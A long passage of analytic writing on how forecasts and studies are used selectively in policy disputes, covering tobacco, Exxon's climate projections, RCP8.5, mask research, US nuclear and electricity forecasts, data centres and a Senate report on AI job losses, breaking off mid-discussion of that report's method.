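The best-known history of the episode is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. Weatherall and colleagues accept that the book establishes what the companies intended, and that public opinion and policy then went largely the way they wanted. It is harder to say whether the campaign caused this. Smoking was part of ordinary life, including for doctors and legislators, and the industry gave politicians a good deal of money. Regulation might have been slow even without the campaign, and historians can't test that.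 Weatherall and colleagues built their network model partly to address this question, but it shows only that such a campaign could have worked. Nobody has a sound estimate of how many years the committee delayed regulation.

### Exxon's private forecasts

The tobacco companies disputed studies of harm that smoking had already done, while the oil industry disputed forecasts, which can later be checked against events. In 2015 journalists began publishing internal papers in which scientists at the oil company Exxon had warned managers about global warming from 1977 onwards. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, scored the forecasts in those papers against the temperatures that followed.

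They began with 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists, and kept every document that gave both projected temperatures over time and the greenhouse gas levels behind them. The 12 that qualified, seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers, contained 16 projections. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and took the other four from outside work.

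Supran and colleagues compared each projection with observations from its publication year to 2019, in two ways. The simpler comparison is in degrees of warming per decade. It can be unfair to a good model, because a modeller who guesses future emissions wrongly will get the temperature wrong too. The other comparison therefore relates warming to the change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, and scales the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

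implied response = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF, where ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C′/C)

Here ΔT is the warming in degrees Celsius, ΔF is the change in forcing in watts per square metre, and C and C′ are the earlier and later concentrations of carbon dioxide. The study used a trend line fitted through all the years. A graph that Exxon circulated to managers in 1982 showed a further 1.3°C of warming as carbon dioxide rose from 450 to 600 parts per million. The change in forcing is 5.35 × ln(600/450), or 1.54, so the implied response is about 3.1°C per doubling of carbon dioxide.

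A projection counted as accurate if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero. Some graphs showed high, middle and low versions, so the result depends slightly on whether one counts every projection or treats each graph as a single forecast.

| Unit counted | Accurate on warming per decade | Accurate on warming per unit of forcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
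| Each projection | 10 of 16 (63%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Each graph or table | 10 of 12 (83%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

This is the source of the headline range of 63 to 83 per cent. On average, the projections predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections from the same era. Of the six that missed on warming per decade, four predicted too little warming and two too much.

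A projection with wide error bars passes the accuracy test easily. Supran and colleagues also calculated skill scores, which don't have this weakness. A score of 100 per cent means perfect agreement with observations, and zero means the projection did no better than assuming no change. The 16 projections averaged 67 per cent on both measures, and the academic and government ones averaged 69 per cent. Individual scores varied a lot. On the forcing measure, the earliest projection, from 1977, did worse than assuming no change. The 1982 graph scored 82 per cent on temperature but only 37 per cent on forcing, so some of its accuracy probably came from errors that cancelled out.

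In public, however, the company's strategy was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect, according to a 1988 internal memo. In 1999 Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million would differ from those of 450, the comparison in the 1982 graph. Between 1979 and 1985, company scientists had also estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, announced that it had detected a human effect. ExxonMobil was still saying in 2004 that scientific uncertainties limited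 any such judgement.

Most of this falls outside selective use in the strict sense, because the company told people that no forecast deserved much trust, even though its own files contained good ones, rather than promoting a favourable forecast. Its remarks about global cooling fit the definition better. In 1997 Raymond questioned the warming forecasts by recalling that some of the same "prophets of doom" had predicted an ice age in the 1970s. A few scientists had, but only about 14 per cent of the peer-reviewed papers from 1965 to 1977 anticipated cooling. In 1977 an Exxon scientist had shown the company's management committee a graph projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years.

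Supran and colleagues have interests as well. Two of them gave expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for divestment from companies that deny climate change, and the Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the work. They disclose the lawsuits and campaigns in the paper. They scored every projection they could find under a stated rule, using documents that anyone can download, so a hostile reader can repeat the calculations. But the score covers only what the company and journalists released, so it omits any other forecasts still in Exxon's files.

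The scores also show that research paid for by an interested party can be accurate. One of Exxon's forecasts, in a paper published in 1985, has a skill score of 99 per cent. A legislator who ignored everything from the company's laboratories would have missed that forecast and several others nearly as good. Executives were biased in what they chose to tell the public, but the scientists' calculations seem to have been free of that bias.

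### One scenario out of three

Researchers needed leaked files to find out what Exxon knew. In a famous case from 1998, a published graph was enough.

Ten years earlier the NASA scientist James Hansen had told the US Senate that global warming had begun, and presented model results for three scenarios. In scenario A, greenhouse gas emissions kept growing exponentially. In scenario B, growth slowed, so the warming influence of the gases rose by about the same amount each year. Scenario C assumed cuts so deep that the warming influence stopped rising after 2000. Hansen's scientific paper of the same year described B as perhaps the most plausible.

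In July 1998 Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia and a well-known opponent of emission limits, testified to a House committee. Congress was then arguing over the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to cut emissions that governments had negotiated the previous December. Michaels compared the warming since 1988 with Hansen's forecast and concluded that the forecast had failed badly. His graph showed only scenario A, although actual temperatures had been far closer to scenarios B and C.

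Michaels must have known about the other two lines, because all three were in the same figure. He had a partial defence, because Hansen had told the Senate that scenario A represented "business as usual", so a critic could reasonably treat it as the forecast for a world without new policies. But a scenario only describes what would happen if emissions followed a certain path. Judging the model requires looking at the scenario closest to actual emissions, and committee members couldn't do that without B and C.

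Supran and colleagues cite skill scores for the three scenarios that range from 38 to 66 per cent on temperature and from 28 to 81 per cent on forcing. The same model can therefore look poor or quite good depending on which scenario a witness shows. Scenario B also turned out somewhat too warm over the following decades, so Michaels could have fairly criticised the model while showing all three scenarios.

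### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

Advocates of climate action have also used the label "business as usual" for the highest of a set of scenarios. The IPCC's 2013–14 reports used four "representative concentration pathways", RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, which researchers named after the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases would trap by 2100. Modellers developed RCP8.5 as a high-emissions scenario, but both scientific papers and popular writing came to describe it as business as usual (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). The label made projections under RCP8.5 look like projections of what would happen if governments did nothing new.

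In *Emissions*, a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) called on people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that more realistic baselines make for better policy. A month earlier, Hausfather had written that business as usual would likely lead to about 3°C of warming. Writers usually gave a range of 3 to 5°C.

Some climate scientists objected less to the substance of the earlier piece than to how it was likely to be used. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, complained that an op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal* had relied heavily on it while dismissing the need for rapid cuts in emissions. The op-ed's author, Ted Nordhaus, had founded the Breakthrough Institute, where Hausfather worked. So Mann was worried about selective use in arguments against rapid cuts. On the blog RealClimate, Gavin Schmidt (2020),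 in *BAU wow wow*, was content to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought the point "not very substantive".

In August 2020, *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* defended the scenario, reporting that total emissions to date were within 1 per cent of RCP8.5 and that it was also the best match to mid-century under current and stated policies. This is a reasonable case for using RCP8.5 to study physical risks over the next few decades. The case for using it to study 2100 is much weaker, because the pathways differ most in the second half of the century, and a good match in the early years is little evidence that the world will go on to burn as much coal as the scenario assumes.

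The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, which campaigns to protect the world's ice and snow, covered the paper in an article by Imdieke headlined *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming*. Imdieke wrote that emissions between 2030 and 2050 would probably fall between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, and that thawing permafrost and similar effects might bring the outcome closer to RCP8.5. People who read only the headline would have missed the lower part of that range.

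Since then, experts have mostly moved towards Hausfather and Peters's view. The IPCC's 2021 report replaced the four pathways with a new set that still included one at 8.5 watts, but judged the likelihood of emissions that high to be low, given recent changes in the energy sector. The group designing scenarios for the next round of climate models has set its highest one below that level. Researchers still use RCP8.5 as a stress test, and anyone can still quote the large number of older studies, many of which contain the phrase "business as usual".

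Campaigners who presented RCP8.5 alone as the expected future were using it selectively by the same standard that applies to Michaels. The four pathways came as a set, so anyone who quoted RCP8.5 could easily have found the other three, and these campaigners already wanted emission cuts. However, many people who repeated the label were scientists studying crops or coral who took a standard input and its usual name from colleagues. No court has opened the campaigners' files either, so nobody can say how many of them knew that the label was wrong.

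### Two camps citing the same mask research

These cases involve a few companies, scientists and campaign groups. In *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses*, Beers, Nguyễn and colleagues (2023) looked for the same habits in material that many Twitter users shared. They collected 5.1 million posts from threads about masks under the accounts of US governors between March 2020 and April 2021, mainly to find out what people were linking to. From 142,000 distinct links, they took the 194 shared more than 100 times, kept those about whether masks work against COVID-19, and merged duplicates. That left 81 articles, videos, web pages and posts with 1,496 citations, which they coded by hand. For comparison, they coded 2,426 citations in 77 highly cited scientific papers about masks.

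Scientists tended to cite studies with similar methods together, so the papers formed separate clusters on the physics of mask materials, epidemiology and public health. Most papers in each cluster suggested that masks helped. The popular pieces drew on much of the same literature, but their citations clustered by conclusion, with one large group of papers for masks and another against. About 6 per cent of citations in the popular pieces criticised the study cited, compared with 1.3 per cent of the scientists' citations. The figure was 9 per cent for popular pieces that opposed masks or reported negative findings, and 4 per cent for the rest.

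Supporters and opponents of masks sometimes quoted different sentences from the same paper. The study that popular pieces cited most found that surgical masks could prevent people with symptoms from spreading coronaviruses and influenza viruses. Supporters quoted or paraphrased that finding from the abstract. Opponents quoted a sentence from the discussion section saying that masks reduced influenza virus in droplets "but not in aerosols".

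Three anti-mask websites quoted a paper that found no significant difference in infections between surgical masks and tighter-fitting N95 respirators. The paper suggested that surgical masks might do instead of N95s, but the websites didn't make clear what it had compared, which made it sound as if neither kind worked. Beers and colleagues call this deceptive quotation and found it mainly among opponents of masks. Both sides chose papers that suited them, but the papers in the pro-mask group all had results that supported masks, whereas the anti-mask group included papers with positive or qualified findings that writers presented as negative.

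A 2015 study was critical of cloth masks in hospitals, but its lead author later published at least ten papers and letters in support of masks. Opponents of masks kept citing the 2015 study and omitted this later work. The study appeared on national television and in a successful legal challenge to a federal mask mandate.

Public records can show that an omission happened, but without internal papers it is hard to tell deceit from laziness. Some of the people behind the anti-mask pages had surely read the studies, since they quoted from the middle of papers. But Beers and colleagues also found pieces with nearly identical citation lists, and some that copied passages outright. A writer who copies a list of references may never have opened any of them. The sample is also unusual, because people who argue under a governor's posts are more political than most. The anti-mask papers got more favourable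 exposure there than the pro-mask ones, 124,000 shares to 76,000, but this is weak evidence of opinion in the country.

### Sarewitz's rival reading

The science policy scholar Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, thinks the problem of selection starts in the science itself, whereas the accounts above place it between the science and the public. A problem like climate change is also a problem of energy, farming, land use, poverty and public health, and each of these has its own experts and sound findings. There is so much good science that people can find a respectable set of facts to support almost any political position. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity". When causes are complicated, Sarewitz argues, "all uses of facts are selective", because nobody can combine all the facts into one complete picture.

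Scientific disciplines also have their own values. When oceanographers proposed to measure global warming by sending sound through the sea, biologists worried about whales. An expert panel could neither confirm nor rule out harm. The oceanographers took its report as permission to go ahead and the biologists took it as support for their objections, because each group was answering the question that mattered in its own field.

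More research may not calm a dispute. Sarewitz gives the example of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy wanted to store nuclear waste. For more than a decade, scientists working for the department estimated that between 0.1 and 1 millimetre of water seeped through the rock each year. After outside reviewers pushed the department to dig a tunnel and take samples, a panel of outside experts put the range at 1 to 30 millimetres, so uncertainty grew as more parties looked. Sarewitz concludes that such disputes are usually really about values and interests, and that they should go to politics, which is designed to settle them. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argues that disputes about science often stand in for disputes about capitalism, risk and the role of experts.

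Accusing a group of using facts selectively can mean something even if every use of facts is selective. The oceanographers and the biologists were choosing between different questions, which nobody can avoid doing, while Michaels was choosing between three answers to one question, from one model, in one figure. A group that picks a question because of its values may still report the answers honestly. Sarewitz allows for something like this distinction in a footnote, where he writes that his argument is not meant to excuse the conscious manipulation of facts, but that getting rid of manipulation would hardly affect the phenomenon he describes.

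This reading does not fit tobacco well. Whether smoking causes lung cancer has an answer, and disciplines did not hold different respectable views on it for long. The companies needed a committee and a public relations firm to make the question look open. People's values do lead them to disagree about how far a government should go to discourage smoking, but the industry spent four decades keeping public attention on the factual question.

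The Exxon record also counts against Sarewitz's argument, at least on how fast the world would warm. Company scientists projected 0.20°C per decade, and academic and government scientists, who had very different employers, projected 0.19°C. Sarewitz's own example of competing climate facts is also weaker now. In 2004 satellite readings showed less warming than thermometers on the ground, which gave sceptics a scientifically credible point, but researchers later traced most of the gap to errors in the satellite and balloon data. Sarewitz is still right that knowing the rate of warming doesn't tell a government how much to spend on preventing it, or who should pay.

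The RCP8.5 dispute fits the theory much better. Competent scientists on both sides had the same emissions data. Those who think governments should insure against disaster have good reason to study the worst case, but planning for the most likely future is a good reason to start with another scenario. The dispute became heated largely because each side feared how the other's numbers would affect policy. The two sides also disagreed about how much coal the world would burn, and the falling cost of renewable energy has largely settled that question.

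The mask study supports Sarewitz in one respect, since scientists did group their evidence by discipline. But the disciplines mostly agreed, and popular writers produced the division. Values probably motivated those writers, because a mask mandate also raises questions of liberty and obligation, but values don't explain cutting the comparison out of a quotation.

Sarewitz proposes a "quiet period" in gridlocked controversies, during which anyone who makes a scientific claim in public debate must also declare their values and private interests. The tobacco companies had already met half of that requirement in January 1954. According to *Jan. 4, 1954*, a document in an archive of industry papers at the University of California, San Francisco, the "Frank Statement" listed its sponsors, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations. Readers could see who was paying, but they had no way to tell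 which studies the committee would leave out.

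## Nuclear power and electricity demand forecasts compared with outcomes

Many energy forecasts from the 1960s to the 1990s are now old enough to check against outcomes, and the US government keeps good records of how many power stations exist and how much electricity people buy. Officials, companies and campaigners used these forecasts in arguments over reactors, coal and the Kyoto Protocol.

### A thousand reactors by 2000

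Until 1975 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. It once forecast 2 gigawatts (GW) of capacity by 1960, where 1 GW is about the output of one large reactor. *Time* later reported the AEC's admission that the country would be lucky to get 0.75 GW. Forecasts then rose as reactor orders picked up, and in 1967 *Resources* noted that the top of each old range tended to become the bottom of the next. In May 1967 the AEC forecast 120 to 170 GW for 1980, but the actual figure was about 52 GW.

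The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) forecast far more US nuclear capacity for 2000 than the actual 98 GW. *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (Gielecki and Hewlett) cites a 1972 forecast of 825 to 1,500 GW. *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski, 2019) gives the AEC's forecast as 1,000 reactors, compared with an actual total of 103. In 1975, the AEC's successor in energy research cut the low case from 850 GW to 625 GW, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

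| Year | Who made the forecast | Expected capacity in 2000 | Multiple of the actual figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 | AEC | 825 to 1,500 GW | 8 to 15 |
| 1974 | AEC | 1,200 GW | 12 |
| 1975 | Energy Research and Development Administration, low case | 625 GW | 6 |
| 1980 | Department of Energy, middle case | 175 GW | 1.8 |

Electricity demand had been doubling every decade, but it grew much more slowly from the mid-1970s, and reactors cost far more than expected. Utilities ordered 259 reactors in all, cancelled 124, and finished none of those ordered after 1973.

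The AEC itself relied on these forecasts to argue for breeder reactors, which turn common uranium into plutonium fuel. The physicist Frank von Hippel described its 1974 argument in letters from Princeton University (1982). The AEC expected 1,200 GW of nuclear capacity by 2000, which would need 5.5 million tons of uranium oxide over the reactors' 30-year lives if none were breeders. It thought the country could recover only 2.6 to 6 million tons before turning to very costly ores. At the same rate per gigawatt, the Department of Energy's later forecast of 175 GW implies a need for only about 0.8 million tons, well below the low end of that supply estimate.

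*Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) describes three Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) cost-benefit studies of the breeder, whose results were very sensitive to assumptions about growth in electricity use. In 1974 the AEC projected about 2,000 GW of nuclear capacity for 2008, enough to supply four times the electricity Americans used that year. Cochran had campaigned against the breeder since the 1970s, but the projection comes from the AEC's own documents. The estimated cost of a demonstration breeder that Congress funded at Clinch River, Tennessee, rose from $699 million in 1972 to more than $4 billion in 1983, when the Senate voted 56 to 40 against further funding.

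Sokolski, who worked to stop the breeder reactor project, argues that the AEC was running out of work on the scale of its budget and needed the project to justify its existence. That may be right, but utilities overestimated too, and many of them lost money as a result. Their 1972 forecasts of new generating capacity were 25 per cent too high for the late 1970s and 60 per cent too high for the early 1980s. The AEC's forecasts for 2000 were much less accurate, though they were also made much further in advance.

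The Department of Energy's conduct a few years later is easier to call selective. The department still wanted the breeder, and it published a draft environmental statement without a new cost-benefit analysis, saying that nobody had done one since 1975. By then its own forecasters had cut expected nuclear capacity in 2020 from 3,300 GW to 290 GW. They had also found that a breeder would be economical only if uranium oxide cost $115 to $205 a pound, but expected a price of $78 in 2020. Officials replied that the law did not require the analysis and that the inputs were too uncertain. Von Hippel called the omission "in effect if not by intention a coverup".

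### The Rasmussen report and its summary

In 1972 the AEC also began a study of reactor accidents to help Congress decide whether to extend a law that limited the industry's liability for them. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. The team drew event trees, which start with a fault and branch at each safety system according to whether it works. It used fault trees to estimate the probability of each failure.

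In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of running a reactor, emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building fails one time in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one release of radiation in a million reactor-years, assuming that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. If the building fails half the time when the cooling has failed, perhaps because one fire damaged both, the risk is five times as high. Engineers call failures with a shared cause "common cause failures", and they are hard to quantify.

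The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the report in October 1975. In its press release, the agency said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. Someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. Advocates of nuclear power, including Rasmussen, widely quoted the executive summary to argue that reactors were extremely safe, according to *NRC withdraws rassmussen summary endorsement* (1979).

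Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the summary, and the NRC set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group included von Hippel and a member from the electricity industry's research institute. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain the error ranges were too narrow. Von Hippel doubted that the method could show with much confidence that the risk of a core melting was well below the limit set by experience.

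They criticized the summary most harshly, because it didn't adequately describe the consequences of an accident or the uncertainty of the estimates. Lewis told the commissioners that it was not really a summary of the report and was meant to tell the public that reactors were safe compared with other risks.

In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent the commission's response to three congressional committee chairmen (Hendrie 1979). The commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could send out the summary only with copies of the review and the commission's response. The commission kept the method, and when someone wrote in about the decision, it replied that it had not withdrawn support for the study as a whole.

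Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. Rasmussen's team had listed small leaks, disturbances in normal running and human error among the important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained the previous September that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. For three years the study's reassuring summary had received more attention than this finding, which could have helped prevent the accident.

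### The opponents' figures

The Union of Concerned Scientists published its own critique, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*, in 1977, two years before the Three Mile Island accident. An anti-nuclear group that now hosts a page for the critique points out that the reactor melted down soon afterwards, which invites readers to treat the accident as proof that the critique was right.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was evidence against Rasmussen's figures, but it did not disprove them. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor each year, with an upper bound near one in 3,000. US commercial reactors had run for roughly 450 reactor-years by the time of the accident. The chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2 per cent on the main estimate and 14 per cent on the upper bound. The accident is therefore a reason to suspect that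 the main estimate was too low, as Lewis's group had thought possible. It is little help in judging the study's predictions of deaths, because the plant released very little radiation.

The campaign against Clinch River shows selective use more clearly. The conservative Heritage Foundation supported the project until 1981. Sokolski, who worked there at the time, recalls telling its research director that the money was going to the home state of Senator Howard Baker, whom the foundation disliked. Within two days the director commissioned a paper against the project. He heard the arguments against it only after learning about Baker.

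In that paper, the Heritage Foundation's *The Clinch River Folly*, Sokolski wrote that official projections for 2000 had fallen from a high of 1,500 GW to a low of 105 GW, "nearly a fifteen-fold decrease". This compares the top of one range with the bottom of another. The middle figures, 1,200 and 175 GW, give a sevenfold drop, which would still have supported his point. But 105 GW, the lowest official projection available, was also the most accurate. The actual figure was 98 GW, much closer to 105 than to the Department of Energy's middle case.

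In a 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Amory Lovins, the best-known advocate of efficiency and small-scale renewable energy in place of nuclear power, sketched a future in which Americans used about 95 quadrillion British thermal units of energy in 2000. They actually used about 99 quadrillion, far less than official forecasts had predicted. But the article also showed small-scale renewable sources supplying about a third of that energy, and all renewables together supplied only about 6 per cent, mostly from dams and wood. Supporters can quote the article accurately but selectively by citing only the total, and critics can do the same with the renewable share.

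People who collect failed forecasts also make mistakes. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences attributes the forecast of 1,200 GW to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. The figure was in the AEC's 1974 statement, and the EIA did not exist until 1977. The EIA's middle forecast in 1980 was 175 GW, which was far more accurate.

### Inputs that came out as results

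*Energy in a Finite World* (1981) was the result of a seven-year study of the world's energy by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna. Its scenarios ran to 2030 and relied heavily on large plants, including nuclear ones. The study presented itself as an objective analysis for political decisions and made urgent policy recommendations.

Bill Keepin examined the computer models while working at the institute. *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (Keepin 1983) concluded that some of the major findings had no scientific justification. *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin 1984) showed that several main results were effectively set in the input data and passed through the models unchanged. For example, if a modeller caps how fast each energy source can grow and the model always hits the cap, the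 output just reproduces the caps. Small changes in the inputs greatly altered the mix of energy sources, although the institute had claimed that its results were robust. In a companion article, the sociologist Brian Wynne argued that the models lent scientific authority to judgements the analysts had made informally.

Defenders of the study answered that Keepin had dealt only with its quantitative part, and that the real dispute was the old one between large central power plants and Lovins's small-scale path. But officials had good reason to care about the quantitative part, because it gave the study its authority. Schrattenholzer (1992), in *The IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992*, later checked the scenarios against newer projections. This comparison shows only how expert opinion had moved, whereas Keepin's method works before any outcome is known. An official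 who gets a forecast from an interested party can ask which results would change without the model.

### The Internet and coal

On 31 May 1999, *Forbes* published "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" by Peter Huber and Mark Mills. Mills had written a longer report, *The Internet Begins with Coal*, for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of the coal industry's Western Fuels Association. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins 1999) reprints the article and the quarrel that followed.

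Huber and Mills assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories needed 1,000 watts. They estimated the Internet's total demand at 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 8 per cent of US electricity. Adding the electricity used to build and run stand-alone chips and computers raised the figure to 13 per cent. They wrote that it was "reasonable to project" that half the grid would power the digital economy within a decade.

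Staff at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and an electronics trade association jointly wrote to *Forbes*, saying that a computer and monitor drew about 150 watts and that the article had counted twice as many business computers as there were. In December 1999, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley recalculated the Internet's total electricity use with measured data and got an estimate about one-eighth as large.

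The dispute reached Congress on 2 February 2000, when a House subcommittee held a hearing called "Kyoto and the Internet". Mills testified that growing digital demand was on a "collision course" with policies meant to reduce coal use. Jay Hakes, the head of the EIA, told the hearing that electricity sales had grown by 2.6 per cent a year from 1985 to 1995 and by 2.1 per cent a year since, although Internet use had grown rapidly.

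*Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (Koomey, 2000) answered Mills's testimony almost line by line. It found that all office, telecommunications and network equipment, including the electricity used to manufacture it, took about 3 per cent of US electricity, not the 13 per cent Mills claimed. A computer and monitor drew 150 to 200 watts. The EPA paid for this work and had an interest of its own because it ran a programme to promote efficient computers, but anyone can check a computer's power draw with a plug-in meter.

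Mills defended his figure as a rough estimate, made because no complete inventory of the equipment existed. He said that more than three quarters of the Internet's electricity went to servers, routers and other equipment that users never saw, and that official statistics counted much of that electricity in a category called "other". If that share was right, correcting the wattage of the computers would have cut his total by a fifth at most, so the best-known error in the article was not the largest. Mills also cited an official survey that put computers in commercial buildings at 4 per cent of national electricity in 1995. His own model gave 6 per cent for all computers that year.

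Koomey replied that almost two thirds of the commercial "other" category was an accounting correction unrelated to computers. The two estimates differed most on the hidden equipment, which is the hardest to check. Koomey's team had measurements of this equipment, while Mills had guesses.

The prediction that digital equipment would use half of the grid's electricity by 2009 was wrong. Retail electricity sales were less than a tenth higher in 2009 than in 1999. Digital equipment could have grown from 13 to 50 per cent of the total only if all other uses combined had shrunk by more than a third, which did not come close to happening.

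Mills made a similar argument in 2013 in *The Cloud Begins with Coal*, which two coal industry groups sponsored. It estimated that the world's digital equipment used about a tenth of all electricity. The date and share in his earlier forecast were both wrong by a wide margin, although defenders can now say that he was merely early, because data centres are driving up demand. A country that built coal plants in 2000 to meet the demand he expected by 2009 would have had little use for many of them.

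Some people used the estimate selectively by continuing to cite 8 and 13 per cent after the Berkeley figures came out, without mentioning the newer figures. Koomey complained that journalists were still doing so, along with "people who ought to know better". Producing an estimate for a sponsor isn't selective use in itself.

### Errors in one direction

Koomey thought that Mills's errors were "willful". Mills's estimates were all too high, by factors of four to 25. That pattern is suspicious, because if six independent estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all six are too high is about 1.6 per cent. But Mills's estimates weren't independent, since someone who sincerely believes that computers use a lot of power will overestimate the power used by computers, servers and routers alike.

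Scoring forecasts against outcomes can show that a forecaster leaned one way, but a lie, an honest mistake and a sponsor's choice of a forecaster who sincerely believes the forecast can all produce the same score. The AEC's forecasts of nuclear capacity were worse than most of Exxon's private forecasts of warming, yet Exxon's public statements were more misleading. The Heritage paper's figure proved nearly right, though its author picked it because it was low.

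Motive is easier to judge from how people respond to a correction. *Forbes* received the letter about the 150-watt computer in June 1999, and Mills read it that month, but according to Koomey he was still defending the 1,000-watt figure in his testimony in February 2000. That could be stubbornness, but ignorance is a less likely explanation. The NRC, by contrast, accepted its reviewers' findings within about four months and wrote to Congress to say so.

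### Data centres now

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Koomey did the 1999 work, now produces one of the main estimates of data centres' electricity use. In a December 2024 report to Congress, it estimated that US data centres used 76 billion kilowatt-hours in 2018 and 176 billion in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity use. That share was about half what Huber and Mills had attributed to the whole Internet in their 1999 *Forbes* article. The laboratory expected data centres' share to reach between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028.

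Even the 2023 figure is an estimate. No agency meters the country's data centres as a group, so the researchers calculated it from shipments of servers and chips and the power each kind draws. Using similar methods, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, estimated that data centres worldwide used about 415 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024. Its scenarios for 2035 ranged from 700 billion to 1,700 billion. Banks, consultancies, utilities and grid operators also publish forecasts.

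Grid operators base their forecasts partly on requests from companies that want to connect. Developers often ask several utilities about the same project to see which can supply it soonest, and some ask before they have land, money or a customer. If ten companies each plan one 300-megawatt data centre and each apply in four places, utilities receive requests for 12 GW, although the companies intend to build only 3 GW. By the end of 2025, large users had asked the main Texas grid operator for more than 200 GW, over twice the highest demand the grid had ever met. A 2025 Texas law charges large applicants a fee and requires them to disclose duplicate requests within the state.

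High demand forecasts suit utilities that earn a return on new power plants and officials who want to keep coal plants open. In July 2025 the Department of Energy warned that hours of blackouts could rise a hundredfold by 2030. It assumed data centres would add 50 GW of demand, a midpoint of outside forecasts. It was less even-handed about supply, because it assumed old plants would close on schedule but counted only the planned new plants that were furthest along.

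Residents who oppose a local data centre also cite high forecasts to warn about bills and water use. Consumer advocates are more likely to stress duplicate requests and low forecasts, because households may have to pay for a gas plant that turns out unnecessary.

AI companies have reasons to cite both low and high figures for electricity use. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. At the 2.5 billion prompts a day that the company reported that summer, that is about 35 megawatts of continuous power, less than many factories use. In October OpenAI urged the US government to help build 100 GW of new generating capacity every year. The two numbers could both be right, because the first leaves out training new models and any growth in use, while the second covers the whole country's needs. Someone who saw only one of them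 would think either that AI's electricity use was trivial or that the country was about to run out of power.

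## Political use of forecasts about AI, jobs and growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on work vary even more than forecasts of its electricity use, partly because people disagree about what counts as losing a job. Unions and their allies in Congress tend to quote the highest estimates of job losses. Companies and opponents of regulation prefer high estimates of growth or low estimates of job losses, sometimes from the same document the other side quotes.

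### The Senate report and its 97 million jobs

On 6 October 2025 the minority staff of the US Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* for Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. In the subtitle, the staff warned that AI and automation could wipe out almost 100 million US jobs within ten years.

The staff began with O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor, which had detailed tasks for 774 occupations. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to rate whether AI or other machines could do each of the 15,638 tasks fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all within ten years. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double, and converted the score into a percentage of employees displaced. They then multiplied each percentage by the number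 of people in that occupation in 2023 and added up the results to get 97 million jobs.

The staff didn't explain how they turned ratings into percentages, and this step matters most. Suppose a task earns three points if it is rated full, two if partial, one if it needs a person and none if impossible, and core tasks count double. An invented occupation has 100,000 workers and three core tasks, rated full, partial and impossible, plus two minor tasks, rated full and needing a person. It scores 14 points out of 24, or 58 per cent, so the method counts 58,000 jobs as lost. But employers would still need people for the core task that no machine can do, and the score doesn't show how many.

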